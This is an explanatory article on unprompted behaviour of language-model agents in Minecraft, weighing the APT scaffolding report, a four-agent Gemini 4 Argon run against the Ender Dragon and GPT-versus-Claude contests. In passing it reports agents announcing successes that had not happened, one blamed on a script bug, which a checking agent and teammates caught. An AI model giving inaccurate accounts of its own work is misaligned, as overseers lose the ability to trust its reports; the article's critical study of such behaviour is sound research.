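# Unprompted behaviour of language-model agents in open-ended games: the reported cases and how they are checked

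## Language-model agents, sandbox games and the meanings of "emergent"

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions as well as words. Researchers often test such agents in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks in a three-dimensional world and build with them. Minecraft's makers tell beginners that "there are no goals", so a player may fight monsters, keep a farm or build a castle. Games that allow so many goals and methods are called open-ended or sandbox games.

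In such a game an agent can do useful or odd things that nobody asked for. APT's developers reported in 2024 that their Minecraft building agent had put up scaffolding, temporary blocks that were not part of the building but let the agent reach a high part of it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that split up the work of a long quest and recovered each other's lost belongings, though nobody had assigned roles or mentioned rescues. Reasoning is only one of several ways an agent can arrive at such behaviour, though readers of these reports often conclude, perhaps correctly, that the agent worked out for itself what the situation called for and would do the same elsewhere.

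### How an agent plays Minecraft

A language model takes in text, and in many current models images, and produces text. It cannot press a key or move a character by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its harness, the software that lets the model act. The harness composes each prompt, processes the model's answer, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Then it calls the model again, with no person steering each step.

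In Minecraft, the harness first describes the state of the game to the model. The model replies with a plan, a command or a short program. A control library carries out the reply in the game, and the harness puts the result, a success or an error message, into the next prompt. Many Minecraft agents rely on PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, a free JavaScript library that lets a program control a character on a Minecraft server. The program can look up the surrounding blocks, dig, build, craft items, open chests, fight and chat. Add-ons by other programmers include one that plans routes with A*, a standard search algorithm, and one that makes the character eat automatically.

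The four agents that Faldor and colleagues ran on Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon worked in this loop. Their task was to kill the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game's longest chain of steps. An agent would write a program, such as one that walks to a given spot and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. It then received text describing the character's position, health and inventory, what it had found, or the error it had hit, and wrote the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and together the agents ran 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Mineflayer supplied the movements and some information that a human player lacks, such as the position of blocks behind solid rock, but no knowledge of what to do or in what order.

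Some developers give the model ready-made commands so that it needs to write little code. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) describes MINDcraft, a platform with 47 such commands. A single command can make the agent find a named player, walk over and hand them four logs. The agent must also use commands to get most information about its surroundings, such as a list of nearby blocks. It can write its own code when no command fits.

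Other agents work from pictures. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of how well agents explore, the model receives a series of first-person frames and responds with key presses and camera movements. The agent in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) uses both text and images, planning from a text list of its inventory and acting on a first-person image.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, put the loop into the notation of reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward. At step t the agent has a history

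h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation, each a an action and each r a reward, a numerical score that the environment may return. A policy π assigns a probability π(a_t | h_t) to every action the agent could take next. In a language-model agent the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, determine π.

The notation helps trace a behaviour to its source. If the goal and standing instructions count as part of the first observation, the model's choice depends on its training, through π, and on what the harness has given it, through h_t. The control library may also affect the behaviour when it carries out that choice. Because π gives probabilities, an agent may act differently the next time it faces the same history. Evidence about how it usually behaves therefore has to come from several runs, each a complete play-through from a fresh start.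 Faldor and colleagues describe one run and note that it cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds.

### Survival and creative mode

Whether an agent needs scaffolding depends largely on the game mode. In survival mode, according to the help page *All Game Modes in Minecraft*, players gather their own materials and face hostile creatures at night. In creative mode, they can fly, have unlimited blocks, and don't need to worry about health or hunger.

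Players also have limited reach. In the game's Java Edition, for which Mineflayer is written, a player can place or break blocks up to 4.5 blocks away, or 5 in creative mode, according to the wiki article *Interaction range*. A survival player who wants to finish a wall twelve blocks high therefore has to get off the ground, using stairs, a neighbouring hill or a pile of dirt. In the dragon run, healing crystals sat on top of tall obsidian pillars. One agent proposed stacking dirt to climb beside each pillar, where a player in creative mode could have flown, then punching the crystal and digging back down.

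Researchers use both modes. In *Orak* (2025), a set of tests built on video games, the Minecraft agent starts in survival mode with an empty inventory. In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), the agent builds on flat ground in creative mode, and its developers control it through Project Malmo, a different interface from Mineflayer.

A pile of temporary blocks is hard to interpret without knowing which functions the agent had, as well as whether the game was in creative mode. Mineflayer's flying functions are separate from its walking functions, and a program has to call them for the character to fly. An agent whose harness doesn't include the flying functions stays on foot even in a world where human players would fly. Mineflayer's ordinary function for placing a block also requires an existing block to place the new one against, so a builder may want a temporary block as an anchor even where height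 is no obstacle.

### The layers that shape behaviour

The stated goal is usually the shortest part of what an agent receives. The table below shows what else can influence an agent's behaviour, using examples from MINDcraft, mostly from a task in which two agents cook a meal together.

| Layer | Instance in MINDcraft |
|---|---|
| Stated goal | Make one cooked rabbit and one mushroom stew, and give all the food to one agent |
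| System prompt (standing instructions and examples) | Advice to divide tasks efficiently and to act like a typical Minecraft player; sample dialogues in which agents share materials |
| Tool names and descriptions | A command for giving items to another player; a block-placing command whose description mentions torches |
| Library defaults | "Modes", automatic behaviours that keep checking the surroundings and respond to them |
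| Retrieved memories | A summary noting that the agent still needs a red mushroom from its partner |
| Game feedback | An error message that lists the ingredients of the stew |
| Other agents' messages | The partner's report that it has handed over the red mushroom |
| Training | Extra training on successful runs, which raised a small model's cooking score from 1% to 18% |

These layers can matter a great deal. White and colleagues tested some of them by ablation, which means repeating an experiment with one component removed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded at 36% of crafting tasks with its full prompts, 12% without the memory summaries, 12% without the sample dialogues, and none without communication between agents. The main crafting test had only 25 tasks, so if the ablation used the same ones, the drop from 36% to 12% was from nine successes to three. The model is also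 old by now. The experiment measured success at set tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about behaviour that nobody requested. Still, the results suggest that what agents do in the game depends on the harness as well as the model.

A system prompt can act by association as well as by command. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, tested models on building tasks and told each one that it was "a construction engineer and also a worker at a construction site". Suppose an agent under that prompt put up scaffolding. No instruction would have requested it, yet scaffolding is an ordinary sight at the workplace that the prompt describes. Prompt leakage is a convenient name for this kind of suggestion, whether it comes from the prompt, the harness, the memory or the setting. (In computer security the same phrase refers to the theft of hidden prompts, which is a different matter.)

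The dragon run contains a plainer case. The agents' objective was to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules, sharing the work as they saw fit. The paragraph setting this objective did not mention notes or tools, but Faldor and colleagues list a shared memory and home-made tools among the run's emergent behaviours. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, and a helper containing one agent's fix for a crafting quirk appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. However, the developers had also given the agents general instructions, the same for every environment, to build reusable tools and record lessons in memory. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the instructions did not specify what to build or record. So the habit of keeping notes came from the prompt, though someone who had seen only the objective would have credited the agents with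 it as well as with the notes' content.

Training is the hardest layer for an experimenter to remove. Gemini 4 Argon's developers point out that the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer before the run began. No edit to the prompt would remove it.

### Three senses of "emergent"

Developers tend to call behaviour of this kind emergent, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

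"Emergent" can mean that the designers did not plan the behaviour. Faldor and colleagues use it roughly this way when they note that no instruction mentioned roles, chests or rescues. In this sense, the word describes the designers' intentions and does not explain how the behaviour came about.

"Emergent" can also mean that the behaviour arises from interaction among agents and is not found in any one of them. Division of labour is the obvious example. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which were not language models, are a well-known earlier case. White and colleagues remark that large groups of MINDcraft agents with various motivations show signs of forming "societies or cultures", but they offer no measurements. Behaviour that emerges this way need not surprise its designers. The cooks in MINDcraft were told to divide the work, but who cooked what still depended on their conversation. Scaffolding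 built by a lone agent cannot be emergent in this sense.

Researchers who compare models of different sizes use "emergent" for abilities that appear only in the larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this usage in 2022 with a list of tasks on which small models scored near chance and large ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures showed gradual improvement. A game report based on a single model cannot show that an ability is emergent in this sense, because that requires results from models of several sizes.

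### Unprompted, unexpected and reasoned

Accounts of surprising agents often also describe their behaviour as unprompted, unexpected and reasoned. A behaviour is unprompted if no instruction, example, tool or stored memory given to the agent requests or describes it. It is unexpected if an observer did not foresee it. It is reasoned if the agent worked it out from the needs of the situation, whether or not it put the reasoning into words. Researchers usually use the term "implicit reasoning" for reasoning that a model does not write out. One can check whether a behaviour was unprompted by reading the prompt, and whether it was unexpected by asking the observer. Whether it was reasoned is much harder to establish, because that depends on a process inside the model.

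A behaviour can fit one description and not the others. During the dragon run, an agent called auratian announced in the chat a success that had not happened. Two minutes later it withdrew the claim, explaining that the message had come from "an unguarded script branch", a line of its program that ran when it should not have. The announcement was unprompted, because nothing in the agent's instructions called for it and the developers had told the agent to report honestly. But it was hardly unexpected, since the developers had assigned a fifth agent to check the players' claims against the record, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. It also involved no reasoning, because a bug produced it.

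White and colleagues describe almost the reverse. Two agents were trying to make a golden carrot, and one gave the other some gold nuggets. The recipient handed three back "so we both have some". MINDcraft's opening message instructs agents to share resources, so the prompt had encouraged the gesture, but an observer would not have foreseen sharing that undid the help. The agent's reason had little to do with the carrot, so a stated reason is weak evidence that an agent has worked out what a task requires.

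Other cases are harder to classify. Seventeen and a half hours into the dragon run, all four agents jumped to their deaths in the void within six minutes of one another. A player who dies returns to its bed in the ordinary world, and once all four had left, the game could unload the dragon's empty realm and reset the dragon, which had got stuck. A newcomer to the game would see a malfunction, but a veteran might not be surprised, because human players use the same shortcut to leave. The agents' instructions contained no game strategy, so the jump was unprompted. The agents had also been inspecting the dragon's internal state and writing down rules between attempts, which suggests that they worked out at least part of the trick themselves. But they may equally have picked it up from the model's training data, and the jump would have looked the same in either case.

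## The Minecraft scaffolding report and the argument built on it

The scaffolding report first appeared in November 2024. *APT* (Chen and Gao, 2025) describes a Minecraft agent that turns a written description, a picture or both into a building. Most Minecraft agents of the time mined materials and crafted tools, following steps that the game largely fixes in advance. Chen and Gao's agent had to plan the layout of a house and then build it. The scaffolding was a side observation with one paragraph and one picture, but the abstract and conclusion also mention it as a sign of what language models might do without instruction.

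### How APT plans and builds

APT calls the language model twice before it places a block. In the first call, the model reads the user's description and writes a "layout synopsis", which lists the parts of the building and their positions, gives the overall dimensions and sets out an order of construction. In the second call, the model turns the synopsis into Python code. The code produces a list in which each entry names a type of block and a place for it, for example

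('oak_planks', start_pos.offset(2, 0, 5))

for a wooden block at ground level, two blocks along and five across from where the agent is standing. Chen and Gao call the two calls together a chain-of-thought module, after the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

An ordinary program then builds from the finished list, using Mineflayer and a small set of actions (placing a block, mining one, jumping, finding a path) adapted from Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent. The model therefore designs the building in advance and does not choose each step during construction. If it included scaffolding in a blueprint on the first attempt, it did so before the agent had failed to reach anything.

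Two other modules can change the plan. The memory module stores past plans, and the harness looks up the one most similar to the new task and pastes it into the second call. An optional self-reflection module takes screenshots of the result from several positions and sends them to the model, along with the description and the code, so the model can write a corrected version.

### Tasks and scores

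Chen and Gao tested the agent on five buildings, with ten trials per task. The table gives the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with memory and self-reflection switched on.

| Task | Specification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden house | 8×8 blocks, 4 high, with a door, windows, a bed and a crafting table | 97.8% |
| Watchtower | 7×7 blocks, 15 high, with lights that come on at night | 96.7% |
| Pyramid | Made of snow and ice | 90.7% |
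| Mansion | 10×10 blocks, 10 high, with two floors, a ladder, a chimney and a flower border | 81.4% |
| Village house | Copied from a picture | 47.5% |

GPT-4o also graded each result from the instructions and a picture, giving marks out of ten for correctness, complexity, creativity and functionality, though not every criterion applied to every task. Chen and Gao chose an automatic grader because human assessment takes a lot of work and can depend on personal taste, but in these trials that meant GPT-4o marked its own designs. None of the four criteria concerns how the agent reached the upper parts of a building, so the scores contain no information about scaffolding, however reliable the grader was.

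The memory made the largest difference, raising scores by 47.3% on average, while self-reflection without memory raised them by 12.8%. Results also varied less from trial to trial with the memory on. Without it, the agent's plans for the same task could differ noticeably, even though Chen and Gao had set the temperature (which controls the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero.

Chen and Gao also compared four OpenAI models. The average scores were 78.22% for o1, 63.02% for GPT-4o, 53.94% for GPT-4o Mini and 43.75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They attribute o1's lead to better reasoning. That may be right, but the averages may not cover the same tasks. o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo worked only with text and skipped the village house, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both did badly. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

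### The reports of scaffolding

Chen and Gao briefly report that "some" of the blueprint code included scaffolding as part of the construction sequence, and they show an example in a picture. They explain that Minecraft players who cannot fly often stack dirt or other temporary blocks to reach higher floors. They say the behaviour appeared "without any explicit prompt for scaffolding", which they think suggests that the model inferred the technique while imagining the best order of construction. They describe this as a potential capability for implicit reasoning and common-sense knowledge.

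The paper does not state how many blueprints contained scaffolding, which buildings they were for, or which of the four models wrote them. If each combination of memory and self-reflection had ten trials on every task, GPT-4o alone produced 200 buildings, so "some" could mean three or most of them. The ablations compared scores with and without these two modules, but did not test whether removing any part of the setup made the scaffolding disappear.

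A similar observation followed in May 2026, with a much newer model. *CraftUtopia* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that builds from a single picture. A designer turns the picture into a three-dimensional blueprint, a project manager divides the blueprint into regions, and foremen plan the work of up to six workers. The team completed three buildings, including a pyramid and a copy of China's Temple of Heaven, in all five trials. According to Fu and colleagues, the workers discovered "without any explicit instructions" how to use scaffolding to reach high places, and took it down when they no longer needed it. They give no count either, and their three-page paper does not include the prompts.

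### What the published prompts contain

Chen and Gao published their prompts, so readers can check whether any of them hinted at scaffolding. In the first prompt, they ask the model to list every element of the building and outline the most logical construction sequence, considering "how building certain parts first could obstruct access to other areas". This is a request about order, and their examples of a good order are floors before upper levels and the roof before the furniture. But it also raises the question of which places a builder can reach, and temporary blocks are an obvious way to reach a high one. Chen and Gao never explicitly asked for scaffolding, but this prompt may have suggested it.

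The second prompt first gives the model the role of an expert in Minecraft and Python. This role is less suggestive of scaffolding than the construction engineer role in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. But expert players do stack dirt to climb, so the role may make the model more likely to show such habits.

The next rules are for the code, and one of them forbids the model to add "air" to the list. Minecraft treats air as a type of block, so a list of blocks can mark a space for clearing by putting air there. The rule probably spares the building program many pointless entries, but it also leaves the blueprint with no way to mark a block for removal. Although the program can mine blocks, the model's code has to end by handing over the list, so it has no obvious way to request demolition afterwards. If scaffolding stayed up in APT's buildings, that would therefore be weak evidence that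 the model meant it to be permanent.

The code has to end with this line:

self.actions.buildStructure(layout, mode='creative')

The word "creative" at the end of the function's name matters because players in Minecraft's creative mode can fly, and a builder who can fly does not need scaffolding. Chen and Gao, however, explain the scaffolding by saying that agents cannot fly. The name is compatible with that explanation, since a Mineflayer character flies only if a program calls the flying functions. A programmer might therefore write "creative" for a builder that has every material but still walks. The word might equally mean that the character flies, or have some meaning particular to this program. The paper does not include the building function's code, and the name alone does not show which meaning is correct.

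Whether the agent needed scaffolding depends on what the function does, but the prompts give the model the function's name and not its code. They also don't mention walking, reach, falling or flight. The second prompt's only hint about the builder's abilities is the word "creative", which anyone familiar with Minecraft would take to mean that the builder can fly. A model that reasoned strictly from that prompt would have had little reason to think scaffolding was necessary.

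The word "creative" does not occur in the first prompt, however, so it could not have influenced the synopsis. The mention of access may have led the model to write the synopsis for a builder on foot, and so to include scaffolding. The second call's instruction not to miss any components would then have led it to include the scaffolding in the code. Alternatively, the scaffolding may have first appeared in the code, perhaps because tall buildings under construction usually have some. The synopsis for the pictured building would help to decide between these explanations, but Chen and Gao do not report what it contained.

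The second call may also include a stored plan, which Chen and Gao introduce as "a possibly relevant plan from past experiences" and tell the model to refer to if it is highly relevant. If a plan with scaffolding had once entered the memory, later blueprints could have copied it. Those copies would not count as unprompted, because the model would have been shown an example of the behaviour. Of ten blueprints with scaffolding, only the first might then be unprompted. The trials without memory would not have this problem, but it is unknown whether any of them produced scaffolding.

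The self-reflection prompt could have led the model to either remove scaffolding or add it. In this prompt, the model receives a picture of the finished structure and has to explain why the code did not produce what the description called for. A dirt pillar beside a house would be a reason to delete the pillar from the code, while a tower with its top missing might be a reason to add a pillar. Scaffolding added at this stage would show less foresight than scaffolding in a first draft, but there would be better evidence that the agent needed it.

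### The argument in six steps

Chen and Gao move from the absence of an explicit prompt to an inference by the model within a single sentence. Written out in full, with the conclusion that readers often add, the argument runs as follows:

1. The blocks served as scaffolding.
2. Their appearance was more than chance.
3. Nothing supplied to the agent suggested them.
4. The model did not merely recall the technique from its training.
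5. So the model inferred from the needs of the situation that scaffolding was called for.
6. So it will make similar inferences elsewhere.

Chen and Gao defend only part of this argument. They assert step 1, offer a narrow version of step 3 and tentatively conclude step 5. On step 6, they write only that the behaviour raises questions about how far language models can generalise human-like problem-solving. They give no support for steps 2 and 4, and their reference to common-sense knowledge fits poorly with step 4, because a language model acquires most of its common sense in training.

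The argument reaches step 5 by elimination. If chance, suggestion and recall cannot explain the scaffolding, only inference from need remains. This works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and the list omits the possibility that the control software placed the blocks by itself. The argument also treats recall and inference as competing explanations, although both can be involved. A builder has usually learned about scaffolding from other people, but still has to recognise that a particular wall needs it. Anyone defending step 4 therefore needs to specify whether the model is supposed to have worked out the technique itself or only that the situation called for it, which is a smaller achievement and a more likely one.

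Step 6 is a prediction, and it could be false even if all the earlier steps are true. A model might correctly infer the need for scaffolding in Minecraft, where it knows the rules well, but miss a comparable need in an unfamiliar game.

### Whether the blocks were scaffolding

A column of blocks next to a tower might be a buttress, a decoration, a mistake in the coordinates or an anchor for the next block. To count as scaffolding, the blocks must lie outside the intended building, and the agent must use them to reach a part it otherwise couldn't. The agent should also place them before it builds that part. Removing them afterwards is good evidence too, but APT can't be expected to do so because of the ban on air.

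Simple geometry shows which parts an agent on foot can reach. *Mineflayer* users often add *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, a free extension that plans routes, and its default values put the character's viewpoint 1.6 blocks above its feet and its reach at 4.5 blocks. Let f be the height of the feet, z the height of the surface that the next block will rest on, and d the horizontal distance to it. The surface is within reach if

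d² + (z − f − 1.6)² ≤ 4.5².

For an agent standing on the ground one block away (f = 0, d = 1), the highest such surface is about six blocks up. The four-block wooden house is entirely within that limit. The pyramid is probably easy to climb as the agent builds it, since its sides can serve as steps, and the mansion has an upper floor and a ladder. The watchtower's fifteenth layer rests on a surface 14 blocks up, so the agent would have to stand about eight blocks off the ground to place it. It could do so without temporary blocks by standing on the unfinished wall and rising with it.

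Among the buildings with stated heights, a walking agent would have the most reason to use scaffolding on the watchtower. Chen and Gao do not say whether the scaffolded blueprints were for the watchtower. If some were for the wooden house, it would be hard to argue that the blocks were there for access.

The extension, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, can also build pillars that the model never planned. By default, it lets a character place blocks on the way to its destination and climb by building a one-block-wide pillar under its own feet. It keeps a list of items to use, named "scafoldingBlocks", and programmers who don't want pillars have to switch them off. If a model requests only a route to a high place, the character may therefore build a dirt pillar to get there.

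Chen and Gao do not name the extension when they describe their pathfinding, so their agent may or may not have behaved this way. They do say that the scaffolding was in the blueprint code, which the model wrote, and this is a good reason to credit the model with it. Their picture alone could not show that the model was responsible, because a pillar looks the same whichever program placed it. If the building program could already climb on pillars of its own, that would count against the idea that the agent needed the scaffolding in the blueprint.

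A record of the agent's actions would resolve most of these doubts. Lee and colleagues use such records to work out the order of construction. In many of their tasks, each part of the building has its own material, so they can see when each material was placed and detect, for example, a roof built before its columns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.3% on this measure and GPT-5 mini 68.6%, while people, who did a smaller set of tasks, scored 90.0%. Identifying scaffolding would also require a record of where the agent stood each time it placed a block. If it stood on the disputed column while placing blocks it couldn't reach from the ground, the column was scaffolding in the full sense.

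Fu and colleagues have a stronger case on this step. Their designer completes the blueprint before any worker starts, so a block outside the blueprint is not part of the building. APT's model writes the building and the scaffolding into the same list, so an observer has to judge which blocks are which. The CraftUtopia workers also took their scaffolding down. Removal is not conclusive, since route-planning software can also break blocks and might dig through its own pillar on the way down. Still, blocks that give access to a high place and then disappear are hard to explain as decoration or error.

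For APT, step 1 is plausible but unproven. Chen and Gao recognised scaffolding in the code, and programmers can often tell what code is for from its comments and variable names, so this is decent evidence that the model planned something that looked like scaffolding. No published evidence shows that the agent stood on it, and the agent would not have needed to if the building program flew the character into position.

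### Evidence for the later steps

Step 2 calls for a count of the blueprints with scaffolding, out of a known total, for each building and each model. The count is needed because faulty code sometimes puts stray blocks beside a wall, and a picture of one striking case cannot show how often this happens. Ten trials per task is also a small number. If one blueprint in ten contains scaffolding, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten independent trials will contain none. A count for CraftUtopia would also have to allow for its shared skill library. The library starts empty, but once the project manager has stored a routine that some workers keep repeating, every foreman can use it, so many pillars might derive from a single discovery.

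Step 3 would have to be tested by ablating the prompts. One could delete the clause about access, replace "creative" with "survival", empty the memory, and see whether the scaffolding persists. Replacing "creative" would be especially informative if the building program stayed the same, because the agent's actual need for scaffolding would be constant while the model's information about it changed.

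Step 4 is difficult because scaffolding is so familiar. Chen and Gao describe it as widespread on real building sites and among Minecraft players in survival mode. They also write in their introduction that language models can reproduce known structures but struggle with original designs. Better evidence would come from a problem that the usual technique fails to solve, or one for which the training data contains no technique.

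Even if the first four steps held, step 5 would still need evidence that the model adds scaffolding when the builder needs it and omits it otherwise. A model that infers the need from the situation should include scaffolding for a tall tower with sheer walls, but not for a low house or once it learns that the builder can fly. A model that adds scaffolding to everything would be doing so out of habit. The layout synopses could also provide evidence. If a synopsis identified the upper walls as out of reach and the code then provided something to stand on, that would directly support the inference, even though models do not always state their real reasons.

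Step 6 needs trials in other settings, with obstacles that agents can't overcome by piling up dirt. CraftUtopia shows that the behaviour is not limited to APT or to OpenAI's 2024 models, since Fu and colleagues used a different harness and another company's model. But their workers applied the same technique to the same kind of problem in the same game.

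## Unprompted tactics in pursuit of a set goal

In a building task, an agent has little to decide beyond the design and the order of work. When the goal is more distant, the agent also has to choose intermediate goals, and a team of agents has to divide the work. The fullest record of such a case is a run that Faldor and colleagues published in October 2026, in which four Gemini 4 Argon agents had the objective of defeating the Ender Dragon and no instructions on how to play. The general instructions asked for tools and notes, and also asked the agents to check the result of each action and not to exploit flaws in the environment or the evaluation.

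The run lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes and included 2,783 programs. The players died 605 times in total, or about once every eleven minutes per player. The game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on higher settings and hunger cannot kill a player. A player who dies in Minecraft also loses only time and whatever it was carrying, so the team could always try again.

### How the team divided the work

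To reach the dragon, Minecraft players first have to make iron tools and build a portal to the Nether, a second dimension full of lava and monsters. Fortresses there hold blazes, burning creatures that yield blaze powder. Players combine the powder with ender pearls, which come from tall monsters called Endermen, to make Eyes of Ender. They follow the eyes to an underground stronghold and use them to open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen steps, each dependent on earlier ones.

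Ten minutes after the first program, an agent called janesick used the game's chat to propose dividing the work. Another, auratian, answered within a minute with a different plan, and a third, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!". Soon gyldenia was looking for food, beds and flint, and the fourth agent, bulicame, was digging for diamonds. Meanwhile, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal. They lit the portal after an hour and 42 minutes.

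The players' objective included deciding how to share the work, so some division of labour was to be expected. But they chose their own jobs, and these changed during the run. For example, gyldenia started out gathering supplies and later destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon.

In the Nether, janesick found a fortress while the other three agents hunted Endermen. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and cannot get under a two-block ceiling. The three agents built low shelters and looked out at the Endermen to draw them in. After five and a half hours of play, a shared chest held 15 pearls. Human players also build such shelters, so the agents may have known the tactic from training. They still had to recognise that it suited their problem and write programs to carry it out.

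### Shared lessons and rescued items

Getting the blaze powder back to the ordinary world was harder. It took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. A fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, also destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the attack, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause of the loss and a fix.

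The general instructions asked for a record of lessons, so turning losses into rules was close to what the prompt requested, although the agents diagnosed this loss themselves. The instruction to report honestly may also explain some of the corrections in the chat. At one point janesick burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

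The agents carried out rescues, though no instruction mentioned them. In one case, auratian drowned on the way to the stronghold and dropped all twelve Eyes of Ender, which had taken the team more than ten hours to make. Dropped items disappear after five minutes. Both auratian and janesick told bulicame, who was eight metres from the accident, exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would disappear. bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

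Faldor and colleagues describe such recoveries as the agents looking out for each other. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but an agent could act this way without any concern for its teammates, because all four had the same goal and none could reach it without the eyes. A rescue that left the rescuer worse off and did nothing for the dragon hunt would be better evidence of helpfulness.

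### How an agent located the stronghold

When a player throws an Eye of Ender, it flies a short way towards the nearest stronghold. One throw shows the direction but not the distance, so a player can walk that way and throw more eyes along the way. The agent janesick instead threw two eyes from different places, minutes apart, and calculated where their paths would cross.

The program for the second throw recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds for up to four and a half seconds. Seen from above, each throw defines a line that starts at a point (x, z) and runs in a direction (a, b). The lines meet where

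x₁ + t₁a₁ = x₂ + t₂a₂ and z₁ + t₁b₁ = z₂ + t₂b₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the distances along each line. Solving for t₁ gives

t₁ = [(x₂ − x₁)b₂ − (z₂ − z₁)a₂] / (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂).

The denominator is zero if the lines are parallel, and the program checked for this before dividing. One of the throws started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from there (a block is one metre wide), at (432, −1376). The real portal room was 43 metres from this estimate.

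The calculation may have been even more accurate than the 43 metres suggests. Both coordinates of the crossing are multiples of 16, the width in blocks of the square columns in which Minecraft generates its world. The eyes were probably pointing at the corner of the column where the stronghold begins, in which case the 43 metres would be the distance from that corner to the portal room.

Speedrunners, who try to finish the game as fast as possible, use the same two-throw method, so the agent probably did not invent it. But the team had no ready-made tool for the job and no strategy notes from the developers, so the agent had to decide that the method was worth using, take the measurements and write working code. This fits how Faldor and colleagues describe the whole run, as a test of turning existing knowledge into programs and teamwork over a long task. They say it does not test play in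 a game the model has never seen.

### The fight and the limits of the run

The portal to the End was open after 13 hours and 17 minutes, so the last of the thirteen steps took longer than the other twelve together. The dragon killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health, and then proposed the dirt pillars. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, with bulicame at 2.5 of 20 health points.

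The dirt pillars closely resemble the scaffolding in Chen and Gao's blueprints, and they are better documented. In the chat, auratian named the problem before offering the pillars as a way to solve it without a pickaxe. The agents' pathfinding plugin can pile up dirt by itself on the way to a high place, but it could not have written those messages. The messages are therefore direct evidence that the model connected the temporary blocks with a specific need, whether or not it had read about the technique.

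The team spent nearly eight hours in and out of the End before the breakthrough, even though Gemini 4 Argon had extensive knowledge of Minecraft and guides to the fight mention early on that the crystals heal the dragon. Perhaps the agents had this fact available but did not recall it, or perhaps they were dying too quickly to act on it. Either way, encountering a strategy in training did not ensure that the agents would use it when they needed it.

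Faldor and colleagues believe this was the first time AI agents had completed Minecraft from start to finish on their own with only the standard Mineflayer library. They mention two community projects that also killed the dragon but gave their agents more help. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools, though it played on the harder Normal setting. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world that speedrunners favour. With more ready-made tools, an agent has less of the method to work out itself, so the DeepMind run is the most useful of the three for studying unprompted behaviour.

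The result still has considerable limits. Besides the Easy setting and the model's prior knowledge, Faldor and colleagues point to the many failures, six restarts of the game server and the information that Mineflayer supplies, which includes the dragon's internal state. Their single run was the first they launched, so they did not pick it from a batch of failures. The model calls up to the win would have cost about $520 at list prices, so repeating the run should be affordable.

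It is also uncertain whether the agents looked up strategies on the web. They had a search tool, which was part of their usual equipment as general coding agents. They probably did not use it to look up strategies, since none of their game programs made a network request and the chat contains no mention of a web source. This evidence is indirect, however, because an agent could have used the search tool without running a program in the game.

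### GPT and Claude teams in two contests

The dragon hunters all ran on the same model and had no opponents. In the same month, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers, published the results of contests between models. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) presents the project as AI alignment research. Swarms of agents can develop useful or dangerous roles and hierarchies, and the researchers wanted to see which ones arise in practice. They built their Minecraft harness on top of Mineflayer and have since released it publicly.

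One contest was Bed Wars, a team game within Minecraft. Each team guards a bed, and its players come back after dying as long as the bed is intact. A team therefore tries to dig through the blocks around the enemy's bed, destroy the bed and then kill the remaining players. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played against ten running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, the GPT team was more aggressive and used more complex tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

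During the contest, a faulty tool left agents unable to break blocks. The GPT agents investigated the fault and shared workarounds with their teammates. Some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up.

That conclusion was understandable. On popular Bed Wars servers the map is protected, and players can break only what other players have placed, so an agent that knew the game might expect some blocks to be unbreakable. The mistake was to stop without trying a different block or command. It is also hard to tell how much of the contrast comes from differences between the models. In a team that shares its findings, one agent's correct diagnosis can reach the other nine, so one lucky guess could make the whole side look resourceful. 快科技 does not give the number of Bed Wars matches or the wording of the agents' instructions. A cleaner comparison would test each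 model many times with the same broken tool and no teammates to consult.

The other contest used Mindustry, a factory-building game that mixes real-time strategy with tower defence. Each side had 50 agents. GPT-6.1 Sol won six of the seven matches. If the two sides had been equally strong, one or the other would have won at least six matches in one series out of eight, so the score suggests, but doesn't establish, that GPT-6.1 Sol was stronger.

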